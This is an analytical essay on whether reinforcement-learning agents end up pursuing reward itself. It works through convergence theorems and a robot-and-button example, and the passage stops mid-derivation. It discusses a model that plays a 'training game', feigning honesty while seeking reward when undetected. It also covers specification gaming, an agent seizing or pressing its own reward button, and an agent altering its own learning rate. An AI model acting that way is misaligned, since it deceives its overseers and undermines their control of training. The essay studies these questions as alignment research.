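# Does only the reward signal matter in the limit of training? The convergence argument and the case for path dependence

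## The argument and its four premises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a training process scores what it did with a number, and a learning rule changes the agent so that high-scoring actions become more common. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and chat assistants this way. Neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and pain.

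According to the convergence argument, two learners given the same rewards for the same behaviour, such as an artificial network and an animal brain, will both end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward if they train for long enough, and their internal learning methods will make no difference to what they end up pursuing. Opponents reply that real training stops far short of that point, that many different behaviours can earn the maximum reward, and that what a learner picks up early determines what it learns later. If the argument holds, studying the reward is enough to know what a trained system will pursue; otherwise, it is necessary to study the course of training as well.

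### A robot, a bin and a button

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner describes a person training an agent to clear up rubbish by pressing a button each time it puts some in the bin. In our version, the agent is an office robot that gets a reward of 1 for each press and 0 for everything else. Reward here means only that number, which the training process uses to update the robot. It doesn't imply that the robot feels pleasure.

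The robot's policy is the rule, learned or given, by which it picks an action in each situation. One can write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. The policy an agent has when reinforcement learning begins is its starting policy. For a robot fresh from the factory that might be random twitching, whereas a language model arrives with a policy that earlier training on text has already shaped. The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets while it learns, with their frequencies: this office, in daylight, with a lot of paper cups and the odd can. Averaging the total reward over that distribution gives the policy a score,

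J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

and a reward-optimal policy is one whose score no other policy beats. The definition leaves room for several policies with the same top score.

The robot's policy does not favour the bin at first. It can come to do so only through exploration, which means trying actions that the current policy does not rate best and learning what reward they bring. If the robot never opens the kitchen cupboard, it never learns that there are cups inside. Exploration can also lead to specification gaming, which means earning reward through a solution the trainer did not intend. For example, the robot might lift a can out of the bin, drop it back in and get a second press.

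In the minute before a press, the robot turned left, passed a chair, faced the window, gripped a can and let go of it above the bin. Credit assignment is the procedure that determines which of those actions, or which of the thoughts and connections behind them, the reward strengthens or weakens, and by how much. After enough rounds, the policy may reach a point where further training no longer changes it. Convergence is the approach to such a policy.

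Here, an agent's values are what its choices pursue, including in situations that its training never contained. In the office, the can lands and the button goes down at the same time, so a robot that pursues tidy floors behaves like one that pursues button presses. Their choices would differ if they had to choose between a clean floor with no press and a press with the rubbish still on the floor. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent needs no explicit internal representation of reward.

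### Credit in networks and in brains

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation, a method that computes, for every weight in the network, how a small change in it would alter the training objective. (A weight is the adjustable strength of one connection.) Policy gradient methods, a common family of rules in reinforcement learning, make sampled actions more likely in proportion to how much better than average they turned out. In the simplest version the change to a weight w after action a is

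Δw = η · (R − b) · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w,

where R is the reward that followed, b is the average reward and η is a small step size. Backpropagation supplies the last factor, which measures how much that particular weight affected the probability of the action. A weight that had no influence on the action gets no credit for it.

Researchers disagree about whether brains can do anything equivalent. On the usual account, dopamine neurons broadcast a single signal over wide areas, corresponding roughly to how much better things went than expected. Each synapse changes according to that signal and its own recent activity. The matching formula is Δw = η · δ · e, where Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, η is the learning rate, δ is the broadcast signal, and e is the trace that recent activity left at the synapse. This rule also credits synapses that were active but didn't contribute to the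 outcome. Over many trials these errors should mostly cancel, except where the activity regularly accompanies reward without causing it.

Turner gives the example of eating pizza. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment then strengthens various thoughts that came before it: that the pizza shop is nearby, that it will be fun to see friends, that a slice in front of a hungry person should go to the mouth. How much each thought is strengthened depends on the credit assignment procedure. Similarly, just before each button press, the robot's camera picks up a can, then the bin, then the trainer's hand moving towards the button. A procedure that gives nearly all the credit to the can detector produces a robot that goes for cans, while one that spreads credit more loosely may produce a robot that also goes for the hand. Both robots had the same experiences and the same reward, but they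 will behave differently once the can and the hand are in different rooms. Someone might therefore expect credit assignment to shape values.

### The premises

A defender of the convergence argument can accept all of this and still think it temporary. The robot that goes for the hand will sometimes leave a can lying, lose reward by it, and change. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every competent learner moves towards more reward.
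2. With enough training, it reaches the maximum.
3. The maximum is the same policy for all learners.
4. The policy fixes the values.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that each learner reaches a reward-optimal policy. Premise 3 implies that they all reach the same policy, and premise 4 that learners with the same behaviour have the same values. If all four premises hold, credit assignment affects how fast a learner trains and the path its training takes, but not its final policy or values.

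If "competent" means reaching the maximum, then premises 1 and 2 are trivially true, and it is an open question whether any brain or network is competent. The argument is interesting only if the word applies to learners that people actually build or meet.

Premises 3 and 4 are also hard to hold together, because they are plausible under different definitions of a policy. If a policy covers only the situations seen in training, premise 3 is plausible, at least for simple tasks, but premise 4 is false, because values include choices in new situations. If a policy covers every situation the agent could ever face, premise 4 is nearly true by definition, but premise 3 is doubtful, because the reward scores a policy only in the situations that training reaches. In Turner's example, an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Every policy that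 reaches the goal also reaches the red object, so the reward scores a policy that pursues reward and one that pursues red objects equally. To keep both premises, a defender needs a training distribution wide enough to eliminate every important tie of this kind.

Some people use "values" to mean something inside the agent, beyond its choices. Under that definition, premise 4 is even harder to defend. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), a mathematical study of which tasks a reward function can express, leaves for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

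The argument has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, learners reach the limit, or get so close that the remaining gap doesn't matter. In the weak form, they need not reach it, but longer training tends to move them toward it. The weak form is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion. A difference between two learners that disappears in the limit may still be large after a billion steps, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

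The weak form does place a burden of proof on anyone whose training plan turns out badly at the optimum but who expects realistic training to stop somewhere safe. They need a good account of why it stops there, particularly if next year's run will be longer. One objection is that the optimum may be the wrong kind of thing to reason from. A reward-optimal policy for anything like the real world would amount to an impossibly large table of right answers, and what is true of such a table may not be even roughly true of a learner with limited memory that is slowly improving. Nor is knowing the optimum always necessary, since people understand a good deal about how chess programs play without knowing what perfect chess looks like.

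### Support for the argument

The works that give the argument its authority mostly support only parts of it. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes the subject as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This defines a problem and what counts as success for a learning method, but it doesn't specify what an agent pursues after any given amount of training. Turner complains that authorities move from this definition to claims about what agents pursue with little or no evidence, and admits that he believed such claims himself even after his doctorate.

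Sutton is also the source of the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, a single number received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, but neither affirms nor refutes it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express (roughly, no reward that looks only at the present step and ignores the history). All this work starts from a goal and looks for a reward to match. The convergence argument starts from a reward and infers the goal that training on it will produce, so even complete success in matching rewards to goals would not settle whether that inference is correct.

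"Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, goes further than the reward hypothesis. It claims that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". A critical reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), establishes that they mean scalar reward, which they think can represent weighted mixtures of objectives and different trade-offs over time. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, presents the idea as a hypothesis that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence. The claim is about how to explain abilities, and it does not include premise 3, that all learners arrive at one policy, or premise 4. For example, a robot could owe all its skill to reward and still choose the clean floor over the button.

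Ajeya Cotra, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, comes much closer to the full argument. Her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), with its *Appendices*, follows an imagined model named Alex, which a company trains on diverse tasks with human ratings and automated rewards. She expects Alex to play what she calls the training game. It would appear honest and helpful, and would act otherwise whenever that brought higher reward and it could escape detection. To expect a powerful model not to do so, Cotra argues, is in effect to claim to understand a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal. (Gradient descent is the repeated small adjustment of weights for which backpropagation does the sums.)

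She also describes what evidence would shift her view. Researchers would first show that a model can recognise the colour red. They would then choose a reward for approaching red objects and correctly predict that the model will instead approach, for instance, purple ones. They would have to make such predictions successfully many times, in different domains. She thought she could learn little from other experiments on the models of the day, because those models lacked the creativity and the awareness of their own situation that the training game requires.

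Her essay also offers an answer to the problem of ties. An agent loses little by following simple rules that worked before if its training is narrow, but no short list of rules covers every case when training is very diverse and full of tricky episodes. An agent that works out afresh how to get the most reward in each episode then does better, and its advantage grows with how often it meets something new. For example, if a robot has cleaned offices, ships and hospitals for trainers with different tastes, those jobs have had little in common except the reward. Turner partly agrees, granting that many tasks in a broad curriculum might jointly reinforce reward-directed thinking, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only on its own kind of task. He adds that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

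Cotra's challenge is strongest where pursuing reward and pursuing the task earn different amounts of reward during training. She thinks this will be common, because human raters make mistakes that an agent can exploit. But where the two earn the same amount, a robot that pursues cans already earns the maximum, so it can keep pursuing them without any fault in gradient descent. Her test is also stricter than the opposing view requires. If chance early in training decides which unintended goal a model gets, researchers won't be able to consistently predict purple over green, even though the model still isn't pursuing red.

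### Path dependence

Turner thinks reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so trained agents will mainly pursue things that accompanied reward in training. He also thinks convergence proofs do not apply to agents that sensibly avoid trying some things. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which learn without a model that predicts the results of actions.

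Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger offered more general terms in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process and its dynamics, including the starting point, the order of events and chance. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly change how the final model acts in new situations, and circuits (groups of connections that together carry out one computation) that form early remain to the end. When it is low, separate runs produce similar models, the order of learning does not matter, and later circuits often replace earlier ones.

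Training could be path-dependent because learning one feature early can remove the pressure to learn another later. For example, a robot that has learned to find a bin by its blue colour makes few mistakes, so it has little pressure to learn the bin's shape. Grokking could instead make training runs converge. In grokking, a network that has long relied on a clumsy solution switches to a general one late in training, and the old circuits disappear.

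One of their hypothetical cases bears directly on the weak form of the convergence argument. A network can acquire either of two features but not both, and small early advantages decide which. The network might be able to move from one outcome to the other, but training stops before it does. An observer comparing the finished models would be right to report path dependence, but a defender of the weak form would also be right to say that the run ended too soon.

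Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which picture fits real training. They group several properties under one name because they guess that these vary together. They are unsure whether models that agree between runs also tend to change more during a run. A commenter on their post doubted that a single answer holds for all of machine learning, and thought it more likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not.

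Low path dependence would still not be enough for the convergence argument to hold. All robots that learn by one method might end with the same policy, but that policy might leave the cups in the cupboard, contrary to premise 2. And even if every run of one method ends with the same policy, a method that assigns credit differently might still produce a different one.

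## What the convergence proofs show, and what they require

Mathematicians have proved versions of premises 1 and 2, the claims that a competent learner moves towards more reward and eventually reaches the maximum. The proofs cover particular learning rules in small, fully specified worlds, so they support the convergence argument only to the extent that real training resembles those worlds.

### Q-learning

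Q-learning is a rule for an agent that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every situation s and action a. Each entry estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives k steps from now counts γᵏ times its face value, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, it changes that one entry:

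Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)].

The new evidence, in brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next situation. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards that sum.

Suppose the office robot carries a can from a desk to the bin for no reward, then drops it in for a reward of 1, which ends the episode. Every entry in its table starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, only the entry for dropping changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, the entry for carrying also changes, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although carrying is never rewarded. After many trips, the entries approach 1 for dropping and 0.9 for carrying.

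Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry in the agent's table approaches its correct value with probability 1. An agent that then always takes the action with the highest entry follows a reward-optimal policy. The theorem assumes a finite world with bounded rewards, in which the average reward and the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and action. The agent needs a separate entry for each situation and action, because Watkins had already shown that the method may not converge correctly if it stores its estimates in other ways. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often.

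Finally, the step sizes have to shrink, but not too fast. For each entry, their sum must be infinite, so that the entry can move any distance from a bad starting value. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise in individual rewards eventually averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth try meets both requirements, and the computer scientist Mark Humphrys shows in his notes on the method that 1/nᵖ does so for any p above ½ and up to 1. If the steps shrink faster than that, the starting value can permanently affect the entry. With an nth step of 1/(n + 1)², for example, the starting value keeps a weight of (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which never falls below one half. If a robot's entry for dropping cans starts at 0 and the reward is always 1, the entry will never rise above 0.5, no matter how many times the robot drops a can.

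When the conditions hold, the agent's starting values stop affecting the result in the limit. To prove this, Watkins and Dayan imagine a deck of cards with one step of experience on each card, the newest on top and the agent's starting table on the bottom card. To take an action in some situation, a player goes down the deck to the first card that matches both, then tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next situation on it and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks further down for another match. The agent's table after n steps of learning contains exactly the best achievable scores in the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the odds in the game approach those in the real world, and the chance of reaching the bottom card within any fixed number of moves goes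 to zero.

This is close to the pure convergence argument. The starting table doesn't affect the final result, and neither does the order in which the agent visits situations. One step of experience need not even begin where the last one ended. Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every action in every situation infinitely many times "may be considered a strong condition", but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, given how little the theorem assumes about the world.

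### Policy gradients

There is a more recent theorem for policy gradient methods. It also uses a table, but the entries are now scores θ(s, a) that express how strongly the agent leans towards each action. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b).

At each step the learner changes every score in the direction that raises V, the expected discounted reward. The slope of V with respect to one score is

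∂V / ∂θ(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a).

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in situation s, with later visits discounted, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that situation. Ideally, learning would stop only when no action has an advantage left, but the slope is also close to zero wherever the agent hardly ever visits the situation or chooses the action, however good the action is.

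For this reason, it was unclear for a long time whether such a learner would reach the best possible expected reward or stall below it. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that the expected reward from every situation approaches the best possible as the number of steps goes to infinity. They assume that the step size is small enough and that every situation has some positive probability of starting a training episode. They also assume exact gradients, which are computed from the average over everything that could happen, whereas a real training run has to estimate that average from a sample.

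Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the starts have to cover every situation. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gave an example in which they do. Each situation in the example leads only back to itself, so an agent that never starts in a situation never sees it. The slope for that situation is always zero, and the final policy does whatever the starting policy did there. Mei and colleagues could not settle the question for worlds whose situations are better connected. When the policy is a table, nothing the agent learns in one situation carries over to another. This makes the proof easier, but it also means that the theorem doesn't support premise 4 outside the training distribution, where the starting policy alone determines what the agent does.

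Mei and colleagues also found how fast the learner improves. In the simplest case, with one situation and one best action, the gap to the maximum after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the learner gives the best action at any point in training. If c is 0.01, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 after 100,000 steps. If c is one in a million, the same guarantee requires 10¹³ steps. They proved that the gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the learner keeps approaching the optimum but never reaches it.

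These theorems show that premises 1 and 2 of the convergence argument are true of at least some learners that weren't designed to resemble each other. A Q-learner estimates values and needs no backpropagation, while a softmax learner adjusts probabilities and doesn't need to store values. They assign credit quite differently, but both end up earning the maximum reward under the stated conditions. The theorems don't extend to premise 3 because, as Watkins and Dayan point out, several policies may be optimal even though the correct table of values is unique.

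### How long the limit takes

Learning that is guaranteed to converge can still take almost any length of time. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One learner starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 for these actions, and the other with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The two starting policies are almost the same, and both learners use exact gradients. The first learner is close to the best policy after 100 steps. The second initially moves towards the action with reward 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

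The slope formula explains the difference. In the second learner, the runner-up action starts with five times the probability of the best one and nearly as large an advantage over the average reward, which is about 0.15 at that point. Its score therefore rises about 4.4 times as fast. Once the runner-up dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action has an advantage of only about 0.1 and a very low probability, and learning becomes very slow. At step 1,000 the two learners would favor different actions. By step 100,000 this difference would have largely disappeared, as the weak form of the convergence argument predicts.

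Waiting is not always an option, however. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed worlds in which the softmax learner needs at least

(c₁/η) · N^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07, on a scale where single rewards lie between −1 and 1. N is the number of situations, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon, or roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count for much; it is 100 when γ is 0.99. Because the horizon sits in the exponent of an exponent, lengthening it by a fixed amount is enough to square the part of the bound that contains N. And the learner has every advantage here. It has exact gradients, it starts equally often in every situation with all actions equally likely, and it never has more than three actions to choose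 from.

The construction is a chain of situations. In each one, the agent can take a reward of about a half immediately or go on towards a reward of almost 1, but going on is worthwhile only if the agent already acts well in the situations that follow. Until it does, the learner makes going on less and less likely. By the time the agent acts well in the later situations, the probability of going on is so low that the gradient is nearly zero. The longer this takes, the lower the probability falls and the more slowly the learner recovers.

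Each situation on the chain takes at least about as long as the situation two places closer to the end, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 steps, the one two places further from the end takes about 32,000, and moving back two more places each time gives 5.6 million and then 13 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, which delayed rewards and long horizons make worse.

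The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) presents this result next to the convergence theorem. It attributes the slowness to the best action's probability getting close to zero, which also slowed the second of Mei's learners.

But Li and colleagues designed this example to be a worst case. They also give no values for the constants, so the formula can't be used to calculate a training time for any actual task. The natural policy gradient, a different learning rule, avoids the problem. It rescales each update so that the visit share d(s) and the action's probability cancel out, leaving only the advantage. Agarwal and colleagues show that it comes within ε of the maximum after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of situations. For a γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.1, that is 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues think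 this helps explain why methods based on the natural policy gradient, such as the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), do better in practice.

Both sides can use this comparison. An opponent can say that two rules with the same limit, starting policy and reward differ by an astronomical factor in how long they take to get there, so the rule determines what the agent is like at any time someone might observe it. A defender can say that engineers will pick the fast rule. I think the defender has the stronger argument about speed, provided that gradients are nearly exact. With sampled gradients, the learner still has to try the good action by chance before it can learn that the action is good.

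Engineers can also speed up learning by adding a small bonus for randomness to the reward (entropy regularization). Mei and colleagues proved that the gap then shrinks exponentially with time, but the learner approaches a different policy. With the same rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a bonus weight of 0.1, it converges to choosing the best action 73% of the time and the runner-up 27% of the time. Removing the bonus at the end would restore the original target and the slower convergence.

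### Actions that nobody can take back

A learner that never tries an action gets no direct evidence about it, however long it trains. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a corridor of rooms with a reward only at the far end, where just one of the four actions in each room leads onwards. If the agent chooses that action less than a quarter of the time, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the corridor. With 600 rooms it is below 10⁻⁷¹, which rounds to zero in single precision even though the agent is far from the optimum.

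Methods that only follow the slope fail in the corridor, but Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms which deliberately seek out unfamiliar situations solve it with a manageable amount of experience. The difference complicates premise 2, because whether a learner is "competent" depends on how it explores as well as on how it learns from what it finds.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner goes further and argues that sensible agents will not explore enough for the theorems to apply. He imagines a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration, a method that updates each situation's value from those of its neighbours until the values stop changing, would eventually send the agent across the world to get it. But Turner argues that an AI that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, so a real general-purpose agent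 won't explore that way and won't be forced to try seizing its own reward button. He concludes that the theorems don't apply "even a little—even in spirit".

Value iteration is an odd example because it works from a complete description of the world and needs no exploration. The argument fits Q-learning better. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires that every action be tried infinitely many times in every state. If an action destroys the robot, the robot cannot try anything again, so the condition cannot hold in a single life without resets.

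Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a formal counterpart in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). An agent is asymptotically optimal if, as time goes on, its prospects approach the best still attainable from wherever it has got to, whichever world of a given class it is in. They show that such an agent has to keep trying everything. As a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. Applied to the event "the agent gets destroyed", this means that the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to bring about its own destruction, which they call incapacitated. (They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself in the first place.)

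The theorem assumes that near-maximal reward is never permanently available, since an agent that recognised a permanent supply could safely stop exploring. All the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave as the theorem describes without that assumption.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent that achieves this kind of optimality in every computable environment, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. The agent sometimes stops collecting reward to explore, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. But asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to eventually do as well as it can from its current situation. A robot stuck at the bottom of a lift shaft can meet that requirement even though another policy would have earned more reward from the beginning.

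Caution can also keep a learner from earning more reward. Consider an ideal learner that updates its beliefs perfectly and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose it earns 1 per step with γ at 0.9, so that continuing as it is would be worth 10. It believes with probability p that opening the kitchen cupboard would end all reward forever, and otherwise that it would double its reward per step, for a total of 20. It opens the cupboard only if 20(1 − p) is more than 10, that is, if p is below one half. A learner that starts with p at 0.6 leaves the cupboard closed and, if no evidence reaches it by another route, never opens it. A learner that starts at 0.4 opens it and, if the cupboard is in fact harmless, earns twice as much from then on. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and more time will not make their behavior converge. Leike and Hutter make a similar point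 more generally in *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality*, where the prior, meaning the learner's starting beliefs, can keep an ideal learner from ever exploring.

Turner has another reason to expect that a robot won't try the button if it already cares about tidy floors and understands its own training. Such a robot can foresee that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and make it care less about floors in future. It should therefore leave the button alone, given its present values. This argument assumes an agent with a good deal of foresight and control over what it tries. A softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so a robot that samples its actions from one will occasionally press the button whatever it foresees, though perhaps only once in a billion steps. Turner accepts that a chance press early in training would make further presses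 more likely. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. This advice makes sense only if early accidents can change the result, as the path-dependent view holds.

### Whether there is a limit to reason about

A critic in a later online discussion thought Turner was conflating two claims. The first is that trained agents would not care about reward even at convergence. The second is that they might well care about it at convergence, but nobody will ever train them for that long. The critic found the second claim a much stronger objection to the standard picture and wanted to know which one Turner meant.

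Turner answered that he had assumed from the start that training would not converge. He then made the stronger claim that people cannot train a general agent to convergence in the real world, in the sense of getting past every exploration problem, and that it often makes no sense to talk about that limit. In his view, anyone who appeals to infinite training has to specify what data the agent sees and in what proportions, whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first, and whether the agent may stop or alter its own learning. He also asked how they would account for the sun dying after a finite time.

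The theorems show that most of these details matter. With a table, the proportions of different situations in training make no difference to the end point, as long as every situation has some share, because the agent can perfect its behaviour in each one separately. The result of Agarwal and colleagues holds for any such mixture. But for policies that cannot represent every possible behaviour, they say that the best one can hope for is to match the best policy the learner can represent, and which policy that is can depend on the mixture. Suppose the robot's network is too small to tell two offices apart, and the bin is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The optimum is to turn left everywhere if the first office makes up 60% of training and right everywhere if it makes up 40%, so even infinite data does not determine a single optimum for this robot unless the mixture is specified.

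The order of the limits also matters, as an observation by Watkins and Dayan illustrates. A learner can save effort by replaying old experience, but if it replays the same sample infinitely often, it ends up with the best policy for that sample, which may not be the best policy for the real world. Suppose the cupboard contains cups on 30% of days and the robot has looked inside twice, finding none either time. Replaying those two visits endlessly will fix its estimate of the cupboard's value at zero, even though it would find cups if it kept making new visits.

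The Q-learning convergence theorem requires step sizes that add up to infinity. If an agent gains access to its own training process and sets its learning rate to zero, the sum is finite and the proof no longer applies. The convergence theorems assume that the learner has no such access, which is less obviously safe for a system that can write and run code than for one that only updates a table of action values.

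Still, the critic was right that the two claims differ, and the difference counts against the boldest reading of Turner's title. If, infinitely often during training, the robot can choose between a clean floor without a press and a press without a clean floor, then a learner that meets the other conditions ends up choosing the press. At that limit, it is a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition. He can defend only a claim about training that stops short of the limit or never includes such choices. This claim is weaker than the title suggests, but it may be all he needs, since it concerns the agents people will actually build.

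### Resets and world models

Defenders have two good replies to the argument from exploration. The simpler one is that most training is split into episodes. In a simulator, a robot can fall down a lift shaft a million times, and each fall is just an episode with a low score. Watkins and Dayan's proof doesn't require each step of experience to follow from the last, and the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues relies on the trainer's freedom to choose where episodes start. Agarwal and colleagues remark that a suitable choice of starting situations in a sense circumvents the problem of strategic exploration. Turner's claim that an AI which tried everything would soon die therefore has little force when someone restarts the program every few minutes.

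Resets help with only part of the problem. They raise d(s) in the slope formula, the share of time that the agent spends in a situation, because the trainer can put the agent there directly. They don't raise the probability that the agent will choose the crucial action once it is there. The learner that Li and colleagues studied started equally often in every situation and still took more than exponential time. A trainer could also choose the actions, by forcing the robot to press the button in some episodes. Q-learning could learn from those episodes as from any others, but a trainer who is worried about button-pressing would not want to force it. A simulator also contains only what its designers put in, so premise 4 remains as doubtful as before for everything they left out.

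The other reply is that a learner with a good model of the world doesn't need to try everything. People don't have to step off a roof to know that they shouldn't. A robot that understands wiring can work out that pressing the button with its own hand would produce the same signal as the trainer pressing it. Value iteration is the extreme case, since it finds the best policy without taking any actions. So an agent may go for something it has never tried. This seems to me the more serious of the two replies, because it becomes stronger as systems become more capable.

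The argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent that knows an action produces reward will choose that action. A planner that picks whichever action has the highest predicted reward will press the button as soon as its model of the wiring is correct. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, but denies that real systems trained by reinforcement learning tend towards AIXI as they improve. A network trained by policy gradients can encode the fact that the button produces reward without using it to choose actions. It will learn to use that fact only if acting on predictions of reward has led to reward during training.

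That can happen. Suppose a network with a memory receives its recent rewards as input and is trained by policy gradient on two levers. Only one lever gives reward, and which one it is changes from time to time. The best policy is to switch levers after a few failures, and once the network has learned this, it will switch with no further change to its weights. The training rule has no model of the levers, but it has produced a policy that uses reward as evidence about where more reward is. So Turner protects his claim less than one might think by restricting it to model-free policy gradient methods. But the network learned this policy because the rewarded lever kept changing during training. If the same lever had always given reward, pulling it without looking at the rewards would also have earned the maximum, and nothing in training would have distinguished the two policies.

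The exploration argument is therefore strongest for actions far from anything the agent normally does, such as taking over the button. It is much weaker for small deviations that ordinary variation will produce anyway. For example, a robot will happen to drop some cans in front of the trainer, and those will earn more presses than cans dropped behind the trainer's back. Either learning rule will then make drops in view more frequent, and the robot needs neither a theory of wiring nor a fatal experiment for this to happen.

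## Calculated examples: which optimum a learner reaches, and how soon

The convergence theorems establish that certain learners end up earning the maximum reward. They don't specify which policy a learner reaches when several earn that maximum, or how long a higher-reward alternative takes to replace an established habit. For a robot with two or three actions, both can be calculated in a page of algebra.

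### Two routes to the bin

Suppose the office robot is holding a can. It can carry the can to the bin along the left or right side of the desks, or put it back on the floor. Either route ends in a press of the button, which gives a reward of 1, and putting the can back gives 0. The starting policy takes the left route with probability 0.10, takes the right route with probability 0.05, and puts the can back with probability 0.85.

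The robot has a softmax policy with one score θ for each action. Raising the score of action a increases that action's probability at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). The average reward R̄ = Σ_b π(b) r(b) therefore changes at the rate

∂R̄ / ∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ_b π(b) r(b) = π(a) · (r(a) − R̄).

The policy gradient changes each score at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage over the average, R̄. At the start, R̄ is 0.15. The score for the left route rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085, and the score for the right route rises at half that rate. The score for putting the can back falls at a rate of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The three changes add up to zero throughout training.

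The two routes have the same advantage, but the left one starts out more likely, so its score rises faster and its lead grows. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. After 11 units, the robot goes left 73% of the time and right 12%. After 61 units, it earns 99% of the maximum reward and goes left 94% of the time and right 4.5%. After about 1,200 units, it goes left 99% of the time and right 1%.

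Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that this happens whenever two actions tie for the highest reward and some other action earns less. They use the result to explain an experiment with language models. Their proof uses v = exp(−θ) for each action, where θ is the action's score. The difference in v between two tied actions never changes. In the robot's case, v starts at 1/0.10 = 10 for the left route and 1/0.05 = 20 for the right, so the difference stays at 10. The odds of left against right are v(right)/v(left) = 1 + 10/v(left), which keep rising because v(left) falls throughout training.

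Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the odds rise without limit or level off. For this rule they rise without limit, because the scores always add up to the same total. The proof shows that the score for putting the can back falls without limit, so some other score must rise without limit. That means v(left) goes to zero. But v(right) is always 10 more than v(left), so it never falls below 10, and the right route's share of the probability goes to zero.

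Under the natural policy gradient, which uses the advantage alone, tied actions always get the same increase. The ratio of left to right therefore stays at 2:1, as Barzdukas and colleagues note, and the robot ends up going left two thirds of the time. It also learns faster, earning 99% of the maximum after a little over 6 units of time. These results assume exact gradients. If the robot has to estimate advantages from its own attempts, the ratio will wander.

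Engineers often add a further term to the objective, and this also affects the tie. A bonus for randomness with weight τ makes the optimal probabilities proportional to exp(r/τ), which depends only on the rewards, so the two routes end up equally likely. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, which engineers measure with a quantity called the KL divergence, leads somewhere else. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum under such a penalty with weight β:

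π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

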